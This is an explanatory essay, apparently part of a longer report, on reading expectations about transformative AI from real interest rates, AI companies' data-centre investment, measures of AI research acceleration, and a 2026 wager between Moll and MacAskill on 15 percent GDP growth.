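People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If most people expected explosive growth, interest rates would therefore have to be high to attract savings. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using long-term real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, to find out what investors expect.

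In the simplest version of their argument,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 percent and a γ of 1, steady growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and certain growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent. The risk of extinction also raises the rate, because people save less for a future they may not live to see. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect great wealth or that they expect a catastrophe.

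Chow and colleagues tested the link between interest rates and growth with inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results when they used inflation forecasts for 89 countries to calculate real rates where such bonds don't exist. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is more doubtful because all the growth rates in these data are far below 30 percent.

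In May 2026 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 2.7 percent, almost exactly what the simple formula gives for 2 percent growth. On the Stanford tracker, which uses 10-year bonds, real interest rates count as mild evidence of transformation because they are high compared with the recent past. Government borrowing and demand for money to build data centers could also explain the high rates.

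A low interest rate rules out less than one might think. A bond that pays out after an explosion (or an extinction) is worth almost nothing to its owner, who is by then either very rich or dead. If investors think this will happen well before the bond matures, with probability p, they will pay about p percent less for the bond. Spread over the bond's life, its yield rises by

increase in yearly yield ≈ −ln(1 − p) / years to maturity

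| Probability of explosion or extinction | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Investors as a group aren't confident that explosive growth will come in the next decade or two. With interest rates at 2.7 percent, they could still give it a 20 percent chance, because many other things move rates by 0.7 points. If the market is wrong, investors also have little profit to make by correcting it. Someone who bets on rising rates may have to wait years for other investors to agree, and the winnings are worth less if everyone is rich.

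Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today. Either effect could be larger, and fear of a catastrophe would push prices down.

### What companies' spending implies

Companies are investing large sums in data centers based on what they expect from AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how productive AI must become to justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and should invest about $755 billion in 2026.

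In Wachter and Wachter's model, a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity, so a company that triples its capital must think its productivity has tripled. About a quarter of AI capital wears out each year. The investment of 2022 was just enough to replace that quarter, which puts the initial stock at $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies will invest a projected $2,452 billion, and

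rise in productivity = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7-fold

The 0.75 is the fraction of the old capital that survives the first year, and the 1.75 allows for replacing worn-out equipment over the next three years. If productivity in the AI sector rises less than 2.7-fold, the companies will lose money.

That boom alone adds about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that in both 2029 and 2030, another boom of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving. If both arrive, the addition is 58 points. The range of 5 to 58 points therefore depends partly on an assumption, because Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chances to represent maximum uncertainty rather than estimating them from investment data.

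Their best-known number, expected long-run growth of about 7 percent a year, doesn't come from AI investment either. It comes from the stock market, using a standard formula for the price of a share:

expected growth of dividends = required return − dividend yield

The estimate's required return is the 2.7 percent real bond yield plus a 5 percent premium for the risk of owning shares, rounded to 8 percent. Subtracting the roughly 1 percent dividend yield on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, leaves implied dividend growth of 7 percent a year. If investors now accept a premium of 3 percent, the same calculation gives about 5 percent. Companies also use profits to buy back their own shares, so dividends per share can grow faster than total profits. The dividend yield was about as low in 2000, just before technology shares collapsed, and no era of 7 percent growth followed.

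Wachter and Wachter raise two objections to their own investment estimate. The spending could be a bubble, like telecom companies' spending on fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. It could also be a race in which each company builds enough to serve a market that only one of them can win. They answer the second objection by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and still get a 2-fold to 6-fold rise in productivity. The method can't answer the bubble objection. Because it measures what managers believe, it gives good evidence that they expect much more than Acemoglu does but only weak evidence that they are right.

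The model also weakens the case for using interest rates as a test. Expected growth in the model is about 7 percent, but the real interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the future is so uncertain that people save more as a precaution. Most of the change is in the extra return investors demand for owning shares. Under the model's assumptions, a real rate of 2.7 percent is compatible with very high hopes for AI.

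### Faster AI research with the same resources

A feedback loop in AI research should show up in AI progress before it shows up in GDP. People who expect an intelligence explosion predict that progress will keep getting faster even if AI companies stop adding chips and staff, while people who expect bottlenecks predict that it will slow down in that case.

Measures of AI capability can't yet separate the two views, because faster growth in resources produces faster progress with or without feedback. METR's time horizon has been doubling faster since 2023 than over the whole period from 2019. But the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's data also raised their investment by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025, and planned to raise it by 98 percent in 2026.

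Comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort by people and chips would separate the two views. Suppose the returns to research are 1. If human effort and computing power for research both grow 2.4-fold a year, efficiency should also grow 2.4-fold. If both start growing 3-fold and efficiency does too, nothing unusual has happened. But if efficiency grew 5-fold a year while both kept growing 2.4-fold, that would be evidence of feedback. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the feedback is still well below the level at which progress would sustain its own acceleration.

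A benchmark's curve can bend because of how its designers award points, so a better measure of progress is the computing power needed to train or run a system of fixed ability. If that amount halves in eight months, then in five, then in three, progress is accelerating however benchmarks are scored. Soto and colleagues add that METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering and machine learning, so even a clear acceleration on them may not extend to other work.

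Companies' figures for how much of their research AI does, such as Anthropic's, are informative but easy to misread. AI's share can rise because it takes over work that people used to do, or because the company does far more of the work that is easy for AI. Suppose a team still runs its usual ten experiments a week, and AI agents now run another 90 that nobody would have bothered to run before. AI then does 90 percent of the experiments, but the team has as much work as ever. It would be more telling if a company could move half its researchers to other work and make progress just as fast.

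The cleanest test would be a year in which a leading AI company's chips and research staff stayed the same. A chip shortage might create such a year. If AI progress continued at its old pace or sped up, limits on computing power would be a much weaker reason to expect slow growth. If progress slowed sharply, software improvements alone would seem insufficient to cause an explosion, at least with the AI of that time. Neither result would show how fast hospitals and factories would adopt the new technology.

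### The bet on 15 percent growth

The wager between Benjamin Moll and William MacAskill is part of a larger agreement from August 2026, the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen join MacAskill's side with $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho joins Moll's with $200,000. In total, MacAskill's side has bet $60,000 on fast growth, and Moll's side has bet $240,000 against it.

The parties check for a 15 percent rise in real GDP per person by comparing each quarter up to the end of 2033 with the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. The bet settles as soon as BEA publishes a qualifying figure, but for results between 14.5 and 15.5 percent the parties will use BEA's third estimate. They will adjust the payments for inflation.

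Neither side has to believe that the probability is 20 percent, which is only the break-even point between them. The stakes are also an imperfect measure of belief, because money is worth less to the winner in a world that has just become 15 percent richer in a year. That should make people reluctant to bet on fast growth even when they expect it. MacAskill avoids part of this problem by having Moll pay any winnings to a charity that works on AI risk, although charities might also have more money in that world.

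The bet measures a spike in growth better than it measures a lasting change. Moll and Ho would win even if output per person grew by 14 percent a year for seven years and ended up 2.5 times as high, but they would lose if it grew by 16 percent in one year and then returned to 2 percent growth. They would also win if explosive growth began in 2035, even though their view of the long run would be wrong.

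Even the Anthropic institute's extreme scenario might not win the bet for the fast-growth side by 2030. GDP grows by 15.4 percent in 2030 in that scenario, but if the population grows by 0.5 percent, output per person rises by only about 14.8 percent, just under the 15 percent threshold. Smaller bets on growth of 5, 10 and 15 percent, each lasting at least three years, would show more about where people disagree, because they would separate Moll and Imas's baseline from Amodei's forecast, which a single 15 percent threshold mostly can't do.
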